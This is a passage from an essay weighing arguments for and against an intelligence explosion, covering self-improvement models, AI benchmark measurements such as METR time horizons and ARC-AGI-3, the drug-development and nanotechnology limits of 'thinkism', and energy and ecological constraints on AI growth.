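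*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains why many recent models nevertheless assume proportion. In these models, A is the computing efficiency of AI that can already do research as well as humans, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Ord, who works at Oxford University, points out that this describes an explosion of labor rather than of intelligence. The models may understate what would happen, since the machines could also make themselves smarter.

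### Scarce chips and slow experiments

Research also needs experiments, and in AI these use a great deal of computing power. If thinking and experiments are both indispensable, so that the scarcer one sets R, then a fixed supply of chips holds R constant once artificial researchers become plentiful. In that case, A runs away only if p alone exceeds 1. Otherwise, progress continues, but slower than exponentially.

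In a less extreme case, better thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, and R might grow as A^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The condition then becomes p + aq > 1. At the difficulty of chip research, a would have to be above roughly 0.2, so most values in that range allow an explosion. At the difficulty of the whole economy, no value of a up to 1 is enough.

Thorstad borrows a simple example of a bottleneck from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If an engineer can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Many parts of AI research could be bottlenecks of this kind, including new factories, electricity supply and long training runs. The usual reply is that researchers would focus on the bottleneck, and that artificial researchers could do so in great numbers. This works when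 the bottleneck is an inefficient training method, but much less well when it is a factory that takes years to build.

Ord shows that the time each round of improvement takes matters even more than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice engineers finish one system before it can help them build the next. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. With p + q = 2 and a starting value of A = 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at time 1. If each generation takes one unit of time, A has reached only 2 by then, and it goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five generations, more than 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

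Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into that time. Ord's illustration comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who imagined artificial researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the series ends after four years. But if no cycle can take less than a month, the series never ends.

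Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Researchers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a new training run takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines may take decades. He expects growth to speed up as machines take over, settle into a faster exponential, and then level off. Ruling out infinite growth in a finite time does little to support Allen's argument, however, because Kurzweil never forecast it. A faster exponential that lasted for several thousandfold improvements would still leave human intelligence far behind.

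In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), who works at the drug company Pfizer, models experiments that intelligence cannot speed up. The model defines intelligence as b, the probability of picking the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, a choice succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)r. If each test takes the same time, the ratio of two agents' success rates is how many times faster the smarter one makes progress.

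If b is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent, and one hypothesis in ten is worth testing, the superintelligence is 4.8 times faster. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but approaches a limit of nine times. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose correctly still needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital one, mainly because each physical test took 100 times as long.

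The limit of nine comes from the definition, since b cannot exceed 1 and the ordinary agent starts at 0.1. In the simulations, the superintelligence was up to 82 times faster than an agent that chose almost at random. The model leaves out the possibility that a better scientist may design shorter tests, run many at once or learn more from each result. Luuk's case is strongest for drugs and materials. He grants that purely digital work avoids much of the delay, and a good part of AI research is digital.

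### Can a mind improve itself?

Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer, doubts that a loop of self-improvement would start. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's 2021 essay as a close examination of the assumptions behind the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. One assumption is that an intelligent being can use its intelligence to make itself smarter. Very intelligent people have existed for a long time, but none has kept getting smarter by thought alone, using each gain to achieve the next.

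Chiang's other example is a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions a machine can run. Some compilers also make the resulting program faster. If a programmer runs such a compiler on its own code, the new compiler may work faster. Repeating the process produces no further speedup, because the code is the same and the compiler has already applied every improvement it can make.

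*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a programmer's reply, accuses Chiang of a layman's understanding of the subject. Chiang describes compilers correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, whereas a system doing AI research looks for programs that do something better, tests them and keeps the best. People are also a poor comparison, because they can't copy their own brains, change part of the copy and compare the results, as engineers routinely do with AI models.

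Part of Chiang's argument still holds. Ord considers an AI agent that keeps redesigning the software around itself while the model inside stays the same. He expects some gains but thinks they are very unlikely to keep growing. This case resembles Chiang's compiler example, and it suggests that an AI system needs fresh training, data or experiments to keep improving.

Chiang thinks that recursive improvement happens in civilization as a whole, where people build on one another's tools and ideas. *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply, largely agrees with him on this but disputes his conclusion about computers. In the equation, R is the effort of a whole research community, so one clever machine would hardly change it. But if an AI company can run a million copies that share their results, it has something closer to a civilization than to a lone genius. Chiang's account of how improvement happens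 is then a reason to take recursive improvement by AI seriously.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He questions the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will follow, ending with machines as far above us as we are above mice. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater before the eighteenth month and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad says that anyone who predicts such growth needs very strong evidence, especially since rapid growth so often slows. As a warning, he cites a famous 1960 model of world population that projected an infinite number of people by 2026.

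Thorstad finds the existing evidence thin. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the idea that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, observing that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have done his work.

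Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He models the rate at which AI improves as the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and lists reasons to expect plenty of effort and little difficulty. For example, engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could simplify the copy and run it faster. Thorstad thinks such early gains are quite plausible, but says Bostrom has not shown that they would continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom himself expects improvements to brain copies to reach diminishing returns.

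Thorstad adds that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

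Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this last point. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown which kind of scale is natural for intelligence, so the diminishing returns that Thorstad sees may partly come from the choice of units.

A smaller claim also needs less proof. Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established growth over many orders of magnitude. But a feedback loop that compressed ten years of AI progress into one and then stalled would still be among the largest events in the history of technology, even though it would fall short of the singularity hypothesis as he defines it. His argument is weaker against that possibility because he accepts that early improvements can come fast.

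### What the measurements can tell us

The best-known measure of recent progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

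By spring 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that unreliable because its tasks are too short, so the chart cannot show whether the acceleration has continued. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test. The system might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

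These figures are evidence against the prediction that AI progress would have slowed by now, but they don't show that AI is causing the acceleration. Companies have greatly increased their spending on chips and staff over the same period, so R would have risen even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much Claude contributes to its research. In a September 2026 post, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. Anthropic reported both figures about its own product and used its own models to rate who led the work.

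Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to cut the total time in half. Anthropic reports that it has found no sustained twofold acceleration, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

More months of good data might not settle whether an explosion is coming. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, even though its early growth looks like the start of a runaway. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for training new models. A fall in those times from months to days would be better evidence of an approaching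 explosion than a rise in the share of code that machines write.

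## Whether more intelligence is enough

Even if AI research sped itself up as fast as I. J. Good imagined, a singularity would follow only if intelligence could keep rising and more of it would solve the problems people care about. Outside critics have denied both premises, and their case against the second has held up better.

### A ladder of minds

Writers on superintelligence often draw intelligence as a line from small animals to geniuses. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) compares this line to the old ladder of evolution, which biologists gave up because bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

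Kelly concludes that every mind is a bundle of different abilities and that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He also thinks engineers face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. He expects hundreds of alien kinds of mind, many of them better than us at something but none better at everything.

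That comparison does not help Kelly's argument much, because machines took over most heavy labor without any one of them doing it all. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, some minds can still be ranked. A mind that is better than another at every kind of thinking ranks higher no matter how each kind is weighted. An intelligence explosion would require improvement only in the abilities used in AI research. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, calls his arguments unconvincing and considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

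Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, because everything else in the physical world does, and asks how we know that the limit isn't us. We don't know where the limit is, but it could be far above human intelligence. The speed of light, for example, is a physical limit about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter.

Kelly's last point was that, as of 2017, he could find exponential growth only in the resources going into AI, not in its results. Kurzweil himself told Kelly that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity. METR's time horizon has since shown something like the regular doubling Kelly asked for, though it measures the length of tasks AI can complete, not intelligence itself.

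### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet's *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), which first appeared with "impossibility" in its title, goes further than Kelly. Chollet argues that intelligence belongs to a system of body, environment and culture, so nobody can raise it far by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

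Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence does not exist. A human brain is specialised in being human, and it might not survive a few days in an octopus's body.

Yudkowsky replies that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds without any regularity, and ours is full of regularities. He illustrates this with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as:

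(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A specialist program that always predicts 73% is right from the first toss, while Laplace's rule of succession reaches about 72.5% after 73 heads and 27 tails. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the specialist program is badly wrong, but the rule reaches about 8% after 7 heads and 93 tails. A human is more general still, and would also notice if the coin strictly alternated. Some methods can therefore be more general than others in a world like ours, and human intelligence is general enough that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky clearly wins this exchange, because an intelligence explosion requires only that some methods be more general than others.

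Chollet's evidence from childhood is harder to dismiss. He writes that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that human children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could manage without them. We can therefore learn little from these children about how much experience a designed mind would need. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

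AlphaGo Zero still needed an environment to learn in. Its designers could easily provide a perfect one because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Developers can do something similar for programming and much of mathematics, but not for medicine.

Chollet also observes that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each of them, only about one person in a thousand would have the full set, which is too few for evolution to favor it. He adds that John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's or ten thousand times faster, so we cannot infer from his career what such a brain would do, just as nobody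 could have predicted the Moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzee.

This is a good answer to the claim that human geniuses mark the limit. But it doesn't show how much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from our brains. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do but could not have built a rocket, which is Chollet's point about culture.

Chollet adds that only civilization, with its billions of brains and its books and computers, could create a superhuman AI, and that the AI could no more create its successor alone than one of us could. Yudkowsky cites a match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players who coordinated their moves online, as a sign of how poorly human brains combine. But Kasparov had learned from other players and their books, so he relied on civilization too. Yudkowsky has a better argument against Chollet's claim that brains were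 never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to wait for their computers, progress might be 50 times faster. Even if that figure is wrong, it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all.

Finally, Chollet argues that science already improves itself and yet advances only at a steady, linear pace. He says physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, which he blames on bureaucracy, but says that the growth of world GDP refutes the general claim. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), takes a position between them. Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely makes a person influential, but thinks science is accelerating because it keeps producing better tools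 for doing science. Part of this dispute is about what to count as progress, since great discoveries could arrive at a constant rate while the economy grew exponentially.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tested

Chollet has also built tests of his view. His ARC-AGI benchmarks give AI systems unfamiliar puzzles, so that memorised knowledge helps as little as possible. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. To score each level, the number of actions a human needed is divided by the number the AI took, and the result is squared and capped at 100%. A system that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains.

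The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best system's score at launch at 0.37% and later revised it to 0.5%. The early results fit Chollet's view. Using software that people had written for one of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, the score that can fairly be compared with March's. In this setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results for a second setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories.

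| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% score with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different setups. In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the same memory features tripled Sol's scores.

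Astra's results are strong evidence against Chollet's 2017 claim that AI systems are specialised in extremely narrow tasks. With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need to explore more than people even when they could solve the games.

The table also partly supports Chollet's claim that a mind's ability depends heavily on what surrounds it. The same model did far better when engineers changed how it remembered. With that change, it beat its best score on the standard setup even with no reasoning effort. But the engineers changed only two settings, so this kind of dependence need not hold AI back for long.

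The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% doesn't mean AI became 125 times more intelligent. The formula squares the ratio and gives no credit for unfinished levels, so a system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 63%, while one that stopped just before the end of each level would score nothing. The games are also predictable and have fixed goals, and the test didn't include designing a better AI. ARC Prize says Astra is not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

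Chollet's position has changed less than the scores have. According to the description of his March interview on the podcast Lightcone (2026), he explains why current systems may be near their limits and why general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach. In April he said that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard there has been real progress, and the foundation's September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls Astra a step change.

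Chollet has also argued that making models larger would not be enough, and that progress would come from systems able to adapt to new problems, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports. That argument still holds if Astra's gains came mainly from new methods rather than larger models. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said it typically doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion because another part of the system becomes the bottleneck. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't affect that argument.

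### Thinkism

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. He writes that no intelligence could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the necessary data aren't in it. Someone has to do the experiments, and these take time because living cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and researchers have to check against reality whether the omissions matter.

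The psychologist Steven Pinker told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." He compared the singularity to jet packs and domed cities, futures that people could picture but never came. This is a fair warning against trusting one's imagination, but it leaves open which problems processing power does solve.

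Kelly overstates his case when he says that smarter physicists would learn nothing. Better thinking can get a great deal out of existing data, though someone has to collect the data first. DeepMind's AlphaFold program, for example, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, then predicted some 200 million more.

Mathematics is the clearest exception to his argument because it needs no experiments. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists claims from a single week in late November. They include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by a mathematician working with Claude, and a theory of quantum gravity that a physicist developed with Astra. Others had yet to confirm these claims. Mathematicians can check the proof by reasoning alone, but physicists will eventually need observations to test the theory.

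### A drug designed in a day

Suppose researchers normally spend four years finding a promising drug and another eight on human trials and regulatory review. These are round numbers, but not unusual ones. If a machine could design the drug in a day, the whole process would still take about eight years instead of twelve, making it only 1.5 times faster.

Better thinking can also help with the trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If machines chose drugs well enough that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. Machines might also pick patients who are more likely to respond, or find a blood test that shows early whether a drug is working. Companies could also test many drugs at once.

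Each drug would still have to be tested in people over time. A side effect that appears after two years cannot show up in a six-month trial, however many patients take part. A blood test that gives early results can shorten later trials, but researchers first have to follow patients through the course of the disease to learn whether the test predicts what happens to them.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how much the wait can be shortened. The company and its government partners settled on the design within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Companies and governments saved time by overlapping the stages and paying for manufacturing before the results were in. So institutions cause a good part of the usual delay. But researchers still had to give some 15,000 volunteers two doses four weeks apart, give as many others a placebo, and wait for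 enough people to fall ill. That wait was short because the virus was spreading fast, an advantage that trials of a drug to slow dementia don't have.

So thinkism is wrong about how soon the benefits of superintelligence would arrive, but those benefits could still be large. Hundreds of new drugs would transform medicine even if they took ten years to arrive.

### Machines that build with atoms

Some singularitarians expect a superintelligence to avoid these delays by building its own tools. Yudkowsky asked why an agent that could design any protein would still depend on the human economy when it could make its own biology and molecular machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had described such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). The second book proposed tiny gears, bearings and arms of diamond-like material that would build products by positioning molecules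 precisely. Kurzweil also relies on nanotechnology, and expects robots the size of blood cells to repair our bodies and connect our brains to computers.

In *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008), the physicist Richard Jones accepted that nanotechnology is possible, since every cell is full of molecular machines. Advocates reason that if evolution could make these machines out of soft proteins, engineers with diamond and rational design should do much better. Jones objected that they were applying ideas from ordinary machinery at a scale where matter behaves differently.

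One difference is thermal motion. In a cell, water molecules constantly bombard every part of a machine, and the parts bend and shake at random. A standard formula gives the typical size of the shaking:

x = √(kT / s)

Here s is the stiffness of the part, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A machine cannot place atoms accurately with an arm that moves this much.

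The other difference is that smaller parts have more surface for their volume. A gear shrunk from one centimetre to ten nanometres has a million times as much. The weak attractions between molecules, which we rarely notice in large objects, then make nearby parts stick together. Proteins are especially sticky, and Jones asked what would stop them from clogging the gears of a robot in the bloodstream. The surface atoms of a very small diamond part may also rearrange and spoil its shape.

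Living cells use both effects. Random motion brings molecules together and stickiness holds the matching ones in place, so proteins fold and assemble without anything positioning each atom. Molecular motors need to be flexible because they bend as they bind and release fuel molecules. Jones thought rigid nanomachines would probably work only in a narrow range of conditions, though he did not claim to have proved them impossible. If they worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures, he thought they would have almost no economic importance.

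Nanotechnology advocates reply that Drexler had allowed for thermal motion. Making a part a hundred times stiffer reduces the shaking tenfold, to about 0.02 nanometres in the example above, and Drexler's designs keep water out by working in a sealed vacuum. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle published simulations of nine molecular tools for building diamond in this way. These replies are somewhat persuasive for the inside of a sealed factory, but less so for a robot in the blood, whose outer surface touches water and proteins. Even a factory has to take in raw materials while keeping contaminants out.

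Drexler also proposed as early as 1981 that engineers start with designed proteins and use them to make better tools. He and Jones therefore agree more than their dispute over diamond gears suggests, though Jones doubts that this approach will lead to diamond.

The field has mostly advanced along the softer route. Chemists have built molecular motors, work that won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and others fold DNA into chosen shapes. Microscopists can move single atoms on a surface, but slowly. Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described. A 2006 US National Research Council review found that theory could not reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would be, and it called for experiments.

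Protein design is the closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's scenario. Programs can now design new proteins to order, and David Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Laboratories still have to make the proteins and test which ones work, and many do not.

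## Energy, materials and ecological limits

Laboratories, chip factories and the data centres that train AI all need electricity, metals and water. Some critics argue that, whatever machines can learn to do, these supplies or the ecosystems that support them will fail before a singularity can arrive.

Kent Peacock, a philosopher at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, directs it at Kurzweil. Peacock (2017), in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, writes that singularity theorists greatly underestimate climate change, the loss of species and the dependence of technology on a healthy biosphere. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, and their combined work supports an argument like this:

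1. An intelligence explosion would need a great deal of computing, which takes energy, materials and a complex industrial society.
2. That society needs a working biosphere for its food, fresh water and tolerable climate.
3. Energy and materials are limited, and people are already damaging the biosphere.
4. Dealing with shortages and damage takes more complexity, and so more energy.
5. These limits will therefore bind before a singularity arrives, or prevent one.

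Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny. Step 5 needs dates, because a limit that takes effect in 2200 would not prevent an event in 2045. Peacock's own conclusion is more modest. He wants information technology to keep developing but warns against counting on hypothetical AI to get us out of an ecological bottleneck. He would rather foster human ingenuity, which has got our species through such crises before.

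### What complexity costs

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, armies and infrastructure, all of which take energy to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits for little energy, but later ones take more energy and achieve less. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in plunder. Once Rome had conquered its rich neighbors, it had to pay for garrisons and administrators out of each year's harvest. It raised taxes and debased its coins just to hold its territory. A society in this position has little in reserve for the next crisis and may break up into simpler units.

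Tainter (1996) argues in *Complexity, Problem Solving, and Sustainable Societies* that if solving modern environmental problems takes more complexity, then the supply of energy per person limits what a society can do. People could look for ways to live on less energy, but the search takes energy too. He describes three possible futures: a crash, a voluntary move to solar power and lower consumption, and continued growth in both complexity and energy use. He calls the voluntary move utopian unless severe hardship makes it attractive, and thinks continued growth is more likely.

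This makes Tainter an awkward ally for critics of the singularity, since he expects people to keep building bigger and more complicated systems. His theory also assumes that solving problems keeps requiring more resources. If AI greatly reduced the resources needed for research and administration, it could offset the diminishing returns, at least for a time. Whether it can is much the same question as whether machines can improve faster than research gets harder.

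### Overshoot and energy return

Overshoot means using resources, or producing waste, beyond what an environment can sustain. It can last a long time because people can draw on an existing stock. If a forest has 10,000 trees and grows 200 new ones a year, villagers who cut down 400 a year will use it up in 50 years, assuming growth stays constant. They will get as much wood in the last year as in the first. LePoire (2023) writes in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation* that natural ecosystems seem to have feedbacks that hold back growth, which the modern economy has so far avoided.

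Exponential growth further shortens the warning before a limit is reached. *Exponential Growth*, a textbook chapter by the physicist Tom Murphy, describes bacteria that double every ten minutes and fill a jar at midnight. At 11:30 the jar is only one-eighth full. Three more jars would give the bacteria just twenty more minutes.

People have predicted overshoot many times. In *Two Murphys, Part 2*, an exchange between Tom Murphy and the energy researcher Dave Murphy, Dave points out that neither Thomas Malthus's mass starvation nor the collapse described in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) has happened. Tom replies that the book's scenarios run to the middle of this century and beyond, and that someone alive at 80 has not refuted a prediction that they will die by 100. His reply is fair, but a forecast with such a long time span cannot be used to determine whether collapse will come before or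 after 2045.

In *The Already-Written Future?*, a post on his blog Do the Math, Tom Murphy responds to an ecologist who wrote that humans have no fixed carrying capacity because they have always found ways to raise it. Murphy says that a record of expansion into a fairly empty world is a poor guide to a full one. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's confidence that a new technology will always replace an exhausted one.

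The ecological argument also uses energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to get it. If an oil field delivers 100 units of energy and takes 5 to drill, pump and refine, its EROI is 20. The share left for everything else is 1 − 1/EROI. The table shows how much energy a society has to produce to have 100 units left.

| EROI | Total production needed | Spent on getting energy |
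|---|---|---|
| 50 | 102 | 2 |
| 10 | 111 | 11 |
| 5 | 125 | 25 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 600 | 500 |

A fall in the energy return on energy invested from 50 to 10 makes little difference, but a fall from 5 to 2 would take workers and materials away from many other uses, including chip factories. If people use the best fuels first, as Tainter's reasoning suggests, complex technology would suffer even while plenty of fuel remained in the ground.

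Dave Murphy, whose earlier work on EROI Peacock cites, now gives a reason to doubt this. He says his recent research shows that oil's return was never very high and that renewable energy has a higher return than fossil fuels. Such comparisons depend on what the analyst counts. Including batteries and power lines, for example, lowers the return for solar and wind. But if Murphy is even roughly right, a shift away from fossil fuels need not leave industry short of energy.

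### Four hundred years of growth

Tom Murphy's best-known argument is a calculation that he published in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math. Energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3%, which gives a tenfold increase every century, and asked how long the world could keep it up. His textbook repeats the exercise from a starting point of 18 terawatts, roughly the rate at which people use energy now. Sunlight strikes the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, so the time until human use equals all of it is:

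ln(174,000 / 18) / ln(1.023) ≈ 400 years

Solar panels covering all of Earth's land, at 20% efficiency, would be enough for only about 250 years of growth in energy use. After 1,400 years, people would need more energy than the sun's entire output, and after 2,500 years, more than the output of every star in the galaxy combined.

Nuclear fusion would not help, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If the energy came from a source other than sunlight, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 1°C after 200 years and by about 8°C after 300. Water would boil in a little over 400 years. Solar power largely avoids this problem because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway, but the supply of sunlight would then limit energy use.

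Murphy extended the exponential trend in energy use to show that it cannot last. He calls his own assumptions deeply flawed and expects energy growth to slow as population levels off. Do the Math's *Discovering Limits to Growth* notes that American energy use has already fallen below the exponential trend.

Some singularitarians accept that resources limit growth. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who worked for years with Bostrom at Oxford, writes in *Energy requirements of the singularity* that no physical quantity with a resource limit can grow exponentially forever. Spreading into space does not change that, because the volume a civilization can reach by expanding at a fixed speed grows with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth.

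The calculation therefore rules out endless growth, but it has almost no bearing on Kurzweil's date of 2045. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, the world would be using about 28 terawatts by then, less than 1/6,000 of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. A critic of that date needs a limit that would take effect within about twenty years.

### Limits within twenty years

Electricity is the most obvious potential limit. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, which would raise their share of world electricity from about 1.5% to 3%. Most data centres still do ordinary work such as email and video. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that AI uses about 0.5% of the world's electricity,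 and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. A rival estimate of 788 TWh for all data centres is higher largely because it includes cryptocurrency mining.

A small share can grow fast, however. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. At that rate, these centres would need as much electricity by about 2038 as the world generated in 2025. The IEA expects slower growth, with their use tripling between 2025 and 2030. If that slower pace continued to 2045, they would use two-fifths as much electricity as the world generates today. Either the growth in AI's electricity use slows well before Kurzweil's date or the world builds power stations on an extraordinary scale. This is the best near-term version of the argument, though AI could keep improving without more electricity if engineers learned to do more with each unit.

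Companies already face equipment shortages. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. In Britain, 140 proposed data-centre schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will not build them all. The pressure also varies widely by place, with data centres using more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

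*Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) charts the delays caused by turbines, transformers, grid connections, power lines, memory and chip packaging on a scale that runs to six years. A six-year delay is long for an AI company, but it would change a forecast for 2045 only slightly. The IEA says the bottlenecks make the fastest growth before 2030 less likely, and that investment in removing them could push demand above its central forecast after that. Companies may run short of money before they run short of turbines. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and plan to spend about 75% more in 2026, and the IEA warns that growth now depends on investors continuing to expect a return.

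Mineral shortages are partly political. Governments have restricted trade in some of the minerals that data centres need for power electronics, and a few producers, notably in China, dominate the supply. Tom Murphy also worries about geology, because miners have used up the best ores and each tonne of metal now takes more digging and does more damage. Recycling helps, but it loses some metal every time. If each round recovers 90%, only a tenth remains after 22 rounds, though that would take more than two centuries for equipment that lasts ten years.

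The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the total from electricity generation. That is a small part of the climate problem, but governments have promised to cut emissions. Some of the increase will last for decades, because American developers who can't get a grid connection are building gas-fired plants on site.

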